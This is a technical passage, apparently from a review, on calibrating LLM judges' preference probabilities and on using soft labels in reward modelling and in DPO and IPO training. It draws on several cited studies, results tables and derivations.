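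The study's main aim was to estimate the chatbots' Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. When every verdict counted as a full win, the ratings from the judges differed from those based on human verdicts by 46 points on average, mostly because they exaggerated the gap between strong and weak chatbots. Using calibrated probabilities instead cut the average error to 18 points. For two evenly matched chatbots, a 46-point error in the gap between them would give a reported win rate of 57%, and an 18-point error would give 53%.

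However, most of this benefit came from making the verdicts less extreme, not from the information in the score gaps. Giving every winner a probability of 0.75 produced an error of 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the fitted slopes in the same test. The researchers picked 0.75 after seeing the human ratings, so the comparison favors it. Still, if a developer only wants averages over thousands of pairs, the size of the correction matters more than its exact shape.

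### Whether a map carries over to another domain

Kargi and Salinas also applied the slopes from the main dataset to the other two. For five judges, none of them Qwen models, the rating error barely changed, from 23.0 to 23.9 points on the newer data and from 32.0 to 32.3 on the French data. This is encouraging for ratings, which average over many comparisons, but it is weaker evidence about individual probabilities. Gemma4-26B's best slope was 0.54 on the main dataset and 0.34 on the French one, so the transferred slope converts a two-point lead into a probability of 0.75, while the slope that best fits the French votes gives 0.66.

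The margins of error transferred badly. They came from conformal prediction, which widens the interval around each new rating until intervals of that width would have covered 90% of the chatbots with known ratings. On the other two datasets, intervals of the original width covered only 71% and 82%. Resetting the width with human ratings from the new dataset raised coverage to about 94%.

Afrin and Shihab tested transfer more directly, though their judges assessed whether single answers were correct rather than which answers were preferred. They fitted each map on 24 answers from one domain, such as mathematics, and applied it to another. With eight small judges and eight domains, they tested 448 transfers. As an alternative to transfer, they fitted maps on just 16 labeled answers from the new domain.

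| Map | Fitted on | Mean Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature | One other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt | One other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature | Seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers, same domain | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 answers, same domain | 0.278 | 12% |

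Recalibration maps fitted on sixteen labels from the target domain did better than every map fitted on other domains. But even the best average score in the table is only just below the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 0.50. Because these judges had so often been confidently wrong, recalibration mainly moved their probabilities toward 0.50.

Platt scaling probably did worse than temperature scaling because its intercept reflects the accuracy rate in the old domain. If 80% of answers were correct there and 30% are correct in the new one, the corrected probabilities will be far too high. A symmetric map for preference pairs has no intercept, so it can't fail in this way, but it can still have the wrong slope, as with Gemma on the French data.

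A bad calibration map can do more harm to a better judge. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw Brier score was 0.299, and a Platt map from another domain made 55% of transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232, which rose to 0.284 with maps from other domains and fell to 0.180 with 16 labels from the new domain. The pattern is the same, though the Sonnet numbers are rough because they come from a single judge and small test sets.

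Afrin and Shihab tested whether the difference in accuracy between the two domains could predict when a map will fail. It correlated only weakly with the harm (0.25), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They also proved that unlabeled data from the new domain can't guarantee a fix. Suppose the judge gives everything in that domain the same score. The true rate could be 0.25 or 0.75, and the unlabeled data would look identical in both cases. Whatever number the map outputs, it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

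A developer training on preference probabilities therefore needs some fresh labels for each kind of prompt that matters, and more as the policy's responses change.

### Combining several judges

Another way to improve a probability is to combine the answers of more than one judge. The simplest method averages their probabilities. Another averages their logits and converts the result back to a probability. If three judges report 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, while averaging the logits gives 0.80 because it gives more weight to extreme reports.

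A third method, extremizing, multiplies the average logit by a factor α greater than 1:

q = σ((α / K) · Σ logit(p_k)).

This is temperature scaling of the average with T = 1/α. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used a similar formula, which beat several common ways of combining forecasts of geopolitical events. Forecasters push averages away from one half, whereas the judge's probabilities in the running example have to be moved toward it.

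*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why an average of probabilities may need to be extremized, or pushed away from one half. One reason is that noise moves the average toward one half, since a forecast near 1 has little room to err upward. scikit-learn's documentation describes the same effect in random forests, which average many noisy classifiers. If the right answer is 0.95 and two judges' logits are off by 2 in opposite directions, the judges report 0.72 and 0.99, which average 0.86. Averaging the logits instead gives 0.95, which fixes this problem without extremizing.

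The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose five forecasters each have a separate clue that favors an event by 7 to 3, so each correctly reports 0.70. Someone with all five clues would multiply the odds and get 69 to 1, or 0.99. The average of 0.70 is too low, and the right α is 5.

If all five have seen the same clue, the right answer is still 0.70. Intermediate cases have a simple formula when each judge is calibrated and their log odds follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ among cases with the same outcome:

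α = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between five judges | α | Combined probability if all report 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Adding judges doesn't solve this, since α can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, even 100 judges who all report 0.70 justify a combined probability of only 0.74.

LLM judges' errors are likely to be strongly correlated, because the judges read the same two responses, are trained on similar text and share biases such as favoring longer answers. Treating these errors as independent is the same mistake as in naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply evidence from related features as if each were new. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) describes how this pushes the classifiers' probabilities toward 0 and 1.

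Whether extremizing helps also depends on what is being predicted. A geopolitical event either happens or doesn't, so enough evidence should move a forecast to 0 or 1. But if 70% of people prefer A, no amount of evidence should move the preference probability past 0.70. Extremizing can correct for each judge's incomplete information about people's preferences, but if five judges output 0.70 because each has estimated the share correctly, extremizing makes the answer worse.

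When Kargi and Salinas averaged the calibrated probabilities of all eight judges on their panel, the rating error fell to 15.9 points, from 18.5 for a typical single judge. If the judges' errors were independent and unbiased, averaging would have cut the error by nearly two thirds. Counting the panel's most common verdict as a full win gave an error of 56 points, worse than the 48 for a typical single judge's verdicts. Like majority labels from human annotators, majority verdicts exaggerate how lopsided a preference is.

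A developer with labels can estimate α instead of guessing it, by fitting one slope to the panel's average logit. This slope accounts for both overconfidence and shared errors, and it can be above or below 1.

### A jury that estimates its own reliability

Judges on a panel can differ a lot in quality. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tried to estimate those differences without human labels. They start from a Bradley-Terry model in which response i has a score s_i, and give each judge k its own parameter c_k:

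P_k(i preferred to j) = σ((s_i − s_j) / c_k).

The method fits the scores and each judge's parameter, c_k, to all the judges' probabilities at once. A judge gets a small c_k and more influence on the scores when its probabilities closely follow a single ranking, and a large c_k when they contradict each other. The parameter works like a temperature, but the method estimates it by comparing the judges with each other.

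The jury consisted of eight open models, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They compared news summaries from the SummEval dataset and chat replies from Topical-Chat. The researchers averaged the results from both orders, then measured how well each method's ranking correlated with human scores.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average win probability | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Bradley-Terry, all judges equal | 0.49 | 0.58 |
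| The same after temperature scaling with human labels | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Reliability parameter for each judge | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Reliability parameter, verdicts only | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a consistent ranking. The reliability parameter adds only 0.01 over the version that treats judges equally, and the researchers report significance tests only against the simple average. The parameters do track judge quality, though. On SummEval, 1/c_k correlated at 0.72 with each judge's agreement with people.

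For six of the eight judges taken singly, a Bradley-Terry model ranked the summaries slightly better when it used only the verdicts than when it used the probabilities. If a judge's probabilities all followed from one set of scores, the two rankings would be identical. So for these small models, the size of the probability added more noise than information. Pooling the jury made the probabilities more useful than the verdicts alone on SummEval, presumably because some of the noise averaged out.

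This method can't replace a labeled set if the goal is a calibrated probability. Doubling every score and every c_k leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the fit shows which judges are sharper than others but not whether the whole jury is overconfident. The method also rewards consistency, even in a judge that always prefers the longer response. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges can survive in the final ranking, because nothing in the data distinguishes a biased majority from a correct one.

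### What a small labeled set can repair

A few hundred labels are enough to estimate the slope of a recalibration map, which fixes the most common problem, probabilities that are consistently too extreme. But recalibration removes only the reliability term of the Brier score and can't add resolution. If the map is strictly increasing and symmetric, it also leaves every verdict unchanged, so a judge that prefers the wrong response will still prefer it, but with less confidence.

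A map from score gaps to probabilities also can't rank two responses that the judge scores the same; the only sensible output for a tie is 0.50. In Sood's sample, 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were exactly 0.85, and 47% of the 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt were ties. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26 pairs, but 18 of those 22 involved a model instructed to be unhelpful. On the other eight untied pairs, it agreed with GPT-5 four times. No function of the score gap could turn these scores into useful training data for telling good responses apart.

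Developers can correct some errors that a single map misses if they know what causes them. Sood suggests letting the map depend on other features, such as topic or response length. For a pair of responses, the difference in length can be added as a term inside the logistic function, because it changes sign when the responses are swapped. Topic stays the same after a swap, so it should change the slope instead. If 90% of people prefer A on coding questions and 50% on chat questions, a judge that reports 0.95 on both needs a T of 1.3 for coding and an infinite T for chat. Estimating the effect of each extra feature requires more labels.

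Averages are easier to repair than individual probabilities. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the overall rate at which a judge approves responses by using its error rates on a labeled set. Applied to a comparison of two policies, the formula is

corrected win rate = (w + q_0 − 1) / (q_0 + q_1 − 1),

where w is the fraction of comparisons in which the judge picks the new policy, q_1 is how often it does so when the annotator does, and q_0 is how often it picks the old policy when the annotator does. If the judge picks the new policy 62% of the time and both rates are 0.80, the corrected win rate is 0.70. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1.

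The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. That is doubtful during training, because the judge will make more mistakes as the responses become harder to tell apart. The correction also doesn't identify which comparisons the judge got wrong, and a training method that assigns a target to each pair needs that information.

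## Training judges and reward models to report preference shares

Training a judge on more comparisons may teach it to tell apart two pairs that it had given the same probability, which recalibration can't do.

Li and colleagues tested two ways to train judges to report preference shares as probabilities written in text. If several annotators have labeled each pair, a developer can average their votes and fine-tune the judge to write that average. If each pair has only one label, the developer can have the judge write a probability, score it against the label, and use reinforcement learning to train the judge to score higher.

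Supervised fine-tuning needs several votes per pair because its loss treats a number as a string of tokens. When the target is "0.7", the loss doesn't favor "0.6" over "0.1" for being closer. If each target is a single vote, the model's most likely output is "1" whenever most people prefer A. If each target is the average of ten votes and the true share is 0.70, the average is exactly 0.7 about 27% of the time, more often than any other value, so the model's most likely output is the true share.

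### A reward that is highest at the true share

If the judge writes p and the label is y, the Brier reward is 1 − (p − y)², which is one minus the Brier score. For a true share s, its expected value is therefore

1 − s(1 − s) − (p − s)²,

which is highest when p = s. Inconsistency also costs reward. If the judge writes 0.60 in half its runs and 0.80 in the other half, its average is right for a share of 0.70, but each answer loses 0.01. An answer without a readable probability gets a reward of 0. Li and colleagues also tested a logarithmic reward, which has the same best answer except very close to 0 and 1, where they clip it.

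Li and colleagues used GRPO, the usual training algorithm, which doesn't maximize this expected reward exactly. GRPO generates a group of answers for each pair and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out this division because it changes the reward's scale. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. That penalty makes the model give up accuracy to stay similar to the reference model.

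Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favor the wrong answer. Suppose the true share preferring A is 0.70 and a group contains two answers, 0.70 and 0.90. The 0.90 answer's reward is 0.04 above the group average when the label is A and 0.16 below it when the label is B. Over many labels, this difference averages −0.02, so training correctly favors 0.70. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two differences into +1 and −1. The average over many labels becomes +0.40, so training favors 0.90.

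With two answers per group, this happens whenever more than half of people prefer A, so training pushes the probability toward 1. Larger groups behave nearly the same way if their answers are close together. Li and colleagues used groups of 32 and a small penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they don't mention removing the division.

### Ten labels on 5,000 prompts or one on 50,000

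Both methods used 50,000 training labels. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one label each. The base models were Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Every training pair appeared in both orders. The test set had 1,000 prompts with ten labels each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, produced all the training labels and the labels for this test set.

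In the table, "share error" is the mean squared difference from the ten-vote share. The ECE and Brier score use the majority of the ten votes as the label and leave out ties.

| Method | Gemma share error | Gemma ECE | Gemma Brier | Qwen share error | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.228 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.145 | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.197 |
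| Vote share of 30 runs | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.151 | 0.184 | 0.208 | 0.221 |
| Token probability | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Token, temperature-scaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Supervised | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
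| Log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

For Gemma, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the token probabilities from 0.129 to 0.083, and Brier training cut it to 0.088. Brier training lowered the Brier score more, from 0.142 to 0.095, compared with 0.122 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling changes no verdicts, so its whole gain comes from calibration. The trained judge is about as well calibrated as the scaled one, so its further gain probably comes mostly from better resolution. The trained judge's agreement with the majority label also rose, from 81% to 87%.

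Brier training gave Qwen an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.153 after temperature scaling, and raised its agreement from 74% to 86%. Training also reduced order bias. Swapping the responses left Qwen's verdict unchanged in 90% of cases, up from 65% with token probabilities.

An obvious next step is to train the judge and then fit a recalibration map to its new probabilities. Li and colleagues don't report this combination.

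### How close the trained judges get to the share

This can't be answered from the ECE and Brier columns, because they are computed against majority labels, which favor exaggerated probabilities. With ten votes per item and ties dropped, a judge that reported 0.95 when the true share was 0.70 would look perfectly calibrated.

The share error is the better guide, and by that measure Brier training has a smaller lead over temperature scaling for Gemma, at 0.076 against 0.084. The 0.076 is a squared error, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about 28 percentage points. Noise in the ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of the 0.076, so the judge's own root-mean-square error is still at least 23 percentage points, which is large for a number that a training method would treat as a measured win rate.

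In some of the examples that Li and colleagues print, the judges look overconfident. On a question about what an anemone is, one response had a preference share of 0.70. Untrained Qwen gave it 0.95, the Brier-trained version 0.99 and the log-trained version 1.00. On a question about a neck rash, where the votes split evenly, the Brier-trained judge reported 0.75 and the log-trained judge reported 0. A few examples don't establish a pattern, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce errors like the one on the anemone question.

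It isn't clear whether the Brier reward or the log reward is better in general. Li and colleagues got better results from the Brier reward and suspect that the log reward's heavy penalties made training unstable. Turtel and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to forecast news events and got a lower ECE with the log reward (0.043) than with the Brier reward (0.057). The model's ECE before training was 0.110. The two trained models had almost the same Brier scores.

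### Tests on human votes

The Gemini labels come from a simulated population of seven personas, including a safety advocate, a "concision champion" and an everyday user. The everyday user has four times the weight of each of the others, so each of the other six has a tenth of the total weight. If only the concision champion prefers the shorter response, that response gets a share of about 0.10. Different weights would have produced different shares and a differently trained judge.

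Li and colleagues therefore also tested the judges on human votes. On PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons with three annotators each, the Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time, versus an earlier published figure of 66% for GPT-4. Its F1 score, which weights wins for A, wins for B and ties equally, was 0.622, barely above GPT-4's 0.618. The comparison doesn't include untrained Gemma, so it doesn't show how much the training helped, and it tests only the judges' verdicts, not the probabilities behind them.

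The other test used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena to predict how often people preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1. The human win rate was 0.43. The trained Qwen judges came closest, with a best estimate of 0.37, while one untrained method estimated 0.74. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one win rate, and an average can be nearly right even when many individual probabilities are wrong. Neither test checks whether 70% of people prefer A when the judge reports 0.70.

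### Asking annotators for more than a winner

Developers can also get closer to the preference share by collecting a more informative label from each annotator. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. A developer can then use 0.75 as a soft label when training a reward model.

The only assumption is that the labels average out to the true share. If the true share is 0.80 and annotators can choose 0, 0.5 or 1, this holds when 60% choose 1 and 40% choose 0.5. The average is the same as with winner-only labels, but each label is less noisy.

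The researchers sampled labels from the probabilities given by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. A small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two-level (winner-only) labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. Training on the exact probabilities gave 81.9%. But winner-only labels were nearly as good for learning the probabilities themselves. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the log loss against the exact probabilities was 0.574 after training on winner-only labels and 0.571 after training on the exact probabilities.

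Including ties made a much bigger difference, which is a good reason not to discard close comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained models on the same number of pairs with and without ties. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the log loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma, while accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than two points. The models trained without ties did worse than always answering 0.50, which would give a log loss of 0.69.

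The sampled labels satisfy the averaging assumption by construction, but labels from real annotators may not. "Slightly better" more naturally describes the size of a difference in quality than the share of people who prefer a response. If two responses are identical except for one typo, everyone may agree that the one without the typo is slightly better. Its preference share is then 1.00, but its label is 0.75. The proposed guideline addresses this only if annotators can estimate other people's preferences.

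### Reward models that output a distribution of scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the model's output instead of the labels. Its reward model assigns probabilities to the scores 1 to 9 for each response, using the token probabilities of the digits. The probability that A beats B is

Σ_s P(A scores s) · P(B scores below s),

and training maximizes the log of this probability for the response that the annotator chose. Equal scores count for neither response, so the loss discourages overlapping distributions.

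This model can represent preferences that a single score can't. A response that some people love and others hate can have a high probability on both 9 and 1. The model can also represent a cycle of preferences. If response A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, response B 1, 6 or 8, and response C 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times out of nine. However, the researchers use the mean score as the reward, so all three responses tie with a reward of 5.

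On RewardBench, this training reduced ECE from 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model to 10.6%, or to 5.2% when the researchers also used labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to steer scores into the top, middle or bottom third of the scale. These figures measure whether the model's confidence in a quality tier is justified, not whether its preference probabilities match the shares of people who prefer each response. The tier labels could even make those probabilities worse. If A is "good" and B is "normal", the training pushes the probability that A wins toward 1, although many people may prefer B because it is shorter.

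### An ensemble that splits the way people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several reward models to represent disagreement among annotators. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes is the preference probability. If seven of ten equally weighted models vote for response A, the probability that A is preferred is 0.70. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if its split matches the annotators' split on every pair. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because errors on different pairs can't cancel.

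In principle, a small ensemble can estimate the preference share, just as a small poll can. If each model copied one randomly chosen annotator, the mean squared error would be at most 1/(4k) for k models, so 25 models would give a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points or less.

In practice, nobody knows each annotator's full preferences, so the researchers build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model on the observed vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, reweighting the ensemble after each addition. They trained eight models based on Llama-3-8B for each of four datasets. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model, which always votes for the majority's choice, and the gains tapered off at around six.

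The model in that comparison is easier to beat than it sounds, because it can only report 0 or 1. On MultiPref, where the average majority is 63%, always answering 0.50 would also beat it, by 0.12 in mean squared error. On Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries where the average majority is 84%, always answering 0.50 would do worse than the model by 0.09, so beating the model there means more. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary reward model that converts its score gap into a probability, but the main results don't include one.

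The ensemble can also show which opinions go together. A developer can train a separate policy on each reward model and let users choose between them, whereas a single probability of 0.70 doesn't show what the other 30% want.

### Whose votes to match and how many to buy

All these methods reproduce the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that treating a judge's labels as the target population's can move the fitted reward away from that population's preferences. The risk can grow when a developer selects the most informative pairs for labeling. Suppose a judge's probabilities are 10 points too high on coding questions and 10 points too low on chat questions. The errors may cancel in a random sample, but they won't if the selected pairs are mostly about coding.

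Matching the population may also be the wrong goal for some prompts. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* says that a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer on highly contested issues.

For a fixed number of labels, the evidence favors collecting one label on each of many pairs over several labels on each of fewer pairs. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on 50,000 prompts with one label each worked better than training on 5,000 with ten each. The training methods also differed, but when they trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 ten-label prompts, it still did worse than with 50,000 single labels. This approach saves only labels, since reinforcement learning has to generate 32 answers for every training pair.

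Single labels also seem to be enough for recalibration, as long as they come from random annotators. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for image and text classifiers, and one randomly drawn vote per example worked as well as the full distribution of votes. Majority labels gave temperatures that were too low. One image classifier got 2.03 instead of 3.18, which left it overconfident about what people would answer.

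Repeated votes are most useful in the test set, where two per pair are enough to estimate the judge's average squared distance from the true shares, as described earlier. It therefore makes sense to buy one vote for each training pair and two for each of a few thousand test pairs, all from the population the judge is supposed to represent.

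## Training on soft labels

A preference probability affects the policy only through a training loss, so the harm from a wrong probability depends on the loss. This harm is easiest to work out for direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and each label sets an exact target for its pair.

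### The target for one pair

DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a policy π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response y, multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

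r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + C,

where C depends only on the prompt. The logarithm is the response's log-ratio. C cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry preference probability is σ(βh), where h is A's log-ratio minus B's. With a soft label p, the log loss is

−p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βh).

Its slope with respect to h is β(σ(βh) − p), which is zero when σ(βh) equals p. The loss is therefore smallest at

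h = logit(p) / β.

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the target gap is 8.5 for a label of 0.70 and 29.4 for a label of 0.95. A hard label of 1 has no finite target, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

A gap of 8.5 means that the policy's odds of writing A rather than B are about 4,800 times the reference policy's odds. A gap of 29.4 means they are about 6 trillion times as high. Small changes per token can produce these factors because log-ratios add up over all the tokens in a response. If both responses have 300 tokens, a gap of 8.5 requires each token of A to become about 1.4% more likely on average and each token of B about 1.4% less likely. A gap of 29.4 requires changes of about 5%.

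The loss constrains only the gap between the two log-ratios. A gap of 8.5 could come from A's log-ratio rising by 4.25 while B's falls by 4.25, or from A's falling by 1.5 while B's falls by 10. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Cal-DPO* that DPO often makes the chosen response less likely than it was under the reference policy. To fix this, they add a target of 1/(2β) for the chosen response's log-ratio and −1/(2β) for the rejected one's. They call this calibration, but it concerns the scale of the log-ratios, and every pair gets the same two targets whatever share of people prefer A.

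### Two kinds of hard label

Hard labels aren't always dangerous, despite the missing limit at a label of 1. Votes from randomly chosen annotators average out to the true share. Because the DPO loss is linear in the label, training on these votes has the same expected loss as training on the share, if the policy treats similar pairs alike.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows the same equivalence for classifiers and tests it on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with many human votes each. Training on one randomly drawn vote at a time worked as well as training on the vote shares when the full set of votes was used, and better when there were only a few votes per image. Images have little in common with chat responses, but the result suggests that soft labels have no special advantage over randomly drawn human votes.

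Rounding, by contrast, turns a judge's probability into 0 or 1. If a judge gives A 0.70 on many similar pairs, every label becomes "A won", and no labels for B keep the gap between A and B from growing. Most comparisons between hard and soft training use hard labels of this kind.

### What a larger β can repair

Suppose a judge multiplies the true log odds by the same factor c on every pair. The DPO target becomes c · logit(p) / β, which equals the target for the true share p with β divided by c. In the running example c is about 3.5, so training on the judge's labels at β = 0.1 gives the same targets as training on the true shares at β = 0.029. Raising β to 0.35 brings the target for a label of 0.95 back down to about 8.5.

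Developers usually try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best policy, so they may correct uniform overconfidence without measuring it. Temperature scaling the labels would have the same effect on the targets.

This equivalence assumes that the policy can fit every pair. A real policy has to compromise between pairs, so each pair's weight matters as well as its target. Near its minimum, the DPO loss has curvature proportional to p(1 − p), so a miss on a pair labeled 0.70 adds 0.84 times as much loss as an equal miss on a pair labeled 0.50. If the judge labels the first pair 0.95 instead, the factor falls to 0.19. Raising β restores the targets but not these relative weights, so the two policies can still differ.

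Training may also stop long before the gaps reach their targets. At the start, h is zero and the push on the gap is β(p − ½). A label of 0.95 pushes 2.25 times as hard as a label of 0.70, although its target is 3.5 times as large. Shorter training therefore makes the gaps for extreme labels smaller relative to those for moderate labels.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that the best β depends strongly on how reliable the comparison labels are. With oracle labels, smaller values of β consistently gave better results. Unreliable labels required a large β to keep the policy from degrading, but this also prevented the big improvements the policy needed. Some of those labels had the wrong winner, and no value of β can correct that.

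A larger β also can't correct errors that vary from pair to pair. The judge described earlier reports 0.95 on both coding questions, where the true share is 0.90, and chat questions, where it is 0.50. At β = 0.1, the correct targets are 22 for coding and 0 for chat, but the judge's labels set both at 29.4. Raising β to 0.13 lowers both to about 22, which is right for coding but still too high for chat.

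Length bias has a similar effect. If the judge adds 0.5 to the log odds of the longer response, every pair's target shifts by 5 toward that response, including pairs on which people are evenly divided. Doubling β halves this shift, but it also halves the part of each target that reflects real preferences.

Order bias can do less damage, because the policy's input doesn't include the order in which the judge read the responses. With a bonus of 1 for the response that comes first, the running example's target is 18.5 if A comes first and −1.5 if it comes second. Over many similar pairs in random order, the labels average 0.66, which gives a target of 6.8, fairly close to the correct 8.5. But if the developer always lists a newer model's responses first, every target moves by 10 in that model's favor.

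Correcting such errors takes human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes a debiased version of DPO that estimates the error in the loss from human-labeled pairs and subtracts it. The DPO loss depends on the label only through the term −pβh, so for the loss above the correction amounts to adding the average of

(judge's label − human label) · βh

over the human-labeled pairs. Where the judge overstates the case for A, this term penalizes a wide gap in A's favor. The method also reweights the human-labeled pairs if their responses came from a different model than the AI-labeled ones. It can correct topic or length bias, but only as far as the human-labeled pairs cover the topics and lengths in question.

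### A target with a limit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) traced DPO's lack of a limit to the logit in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. In their general objective, the policy maximizes the average of an increasing function of the preference probability, minus τ times the KL divergence. If that function is the logit and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same optimal policy as DPO. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself.

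The IPO loss is a squared error. With A listed first, the target for the gap h is p/τ. With B listed first, the target for −h is (1 − p)/τ. Adding the two squared errors gives

(h − p/τ)² + (h + (1 − p)/τ)²,

which is smallest halfway between p/τ and −(1 − p)/τ, at

h = (p − ½) / τ.

The table compares the two methods. The last column uses τ = 0.025 to make IPO's targets comparable to DPO's near p = ½, where the logit is roughly 4(p − ½).

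| Label | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| 1 | no limit | 5.0 | 20.0 |

A limit matters mainly because the KL penalty stops working without one. If everyone prefers A to B, the best DPO policy never writes B, however large the penalty. Small samples can produce the same result by chance. When the true share preferring A is 0.80, three random votes all favor A about half the time, and a policy that fits those votes exactly also never writes B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward models avoid this in practice because they underfit, which keeps their score gaps finite. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes the difference between DPO and IPO to their objectives, since DPO's implicit reward has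 no upper bound and can outweigh the KL penalty, while IPO's preferences are bounded.

The logit also heavily rewards tiny improvements at the top of the scale. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the logit as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. Few developers would value those improvements equally, and no judge can reliably distinguish 0.99 from 0.999.

The experiments behind IPO use only three or four possible responses and no language model. In one experiment, DPO put all its probability on a single response at every penalty setting, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

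Another example is less convincing. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe one response that beats all three of its rivals 75% of the time, and another that beats one rival 99% of the time and loses to the other two. They report that DPO favored the second. That ranking can't minimize the DPO loss if every pair appears equally often, because at the minimum each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. The response with more wins must therefore get the higher score. The result may come from uneven sampling or unfinished training.

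Soft labels remove much of the reason for a limit, because a calibrated 0.70 already has a finite DPO target. The limit matters more when the labels are token probabilities of 0.9999, which would set a DPO target of 92 at β = 0.1.

With IPO, no single change in τ cancels the error of a judge that is uniformly overconfident in log odds. The table applies the running example's overconfidence factor of about 3.5 to three pairs. The last column uses a higher τ of 0.225, which restores the correct target for the 70% pair.

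| True share | Judge's label | Correct IPO target, τ = 0.1 | Judge's target, τ = 0.1 | Judge's target, τ = 0.225 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.9995 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

After this adjustment, the policy would learn almost the same thing from a 70% preference as from a 90% one. A developer using IPO should therefore recalibrate the labels first, whereas with DPO a search over β may be enough.

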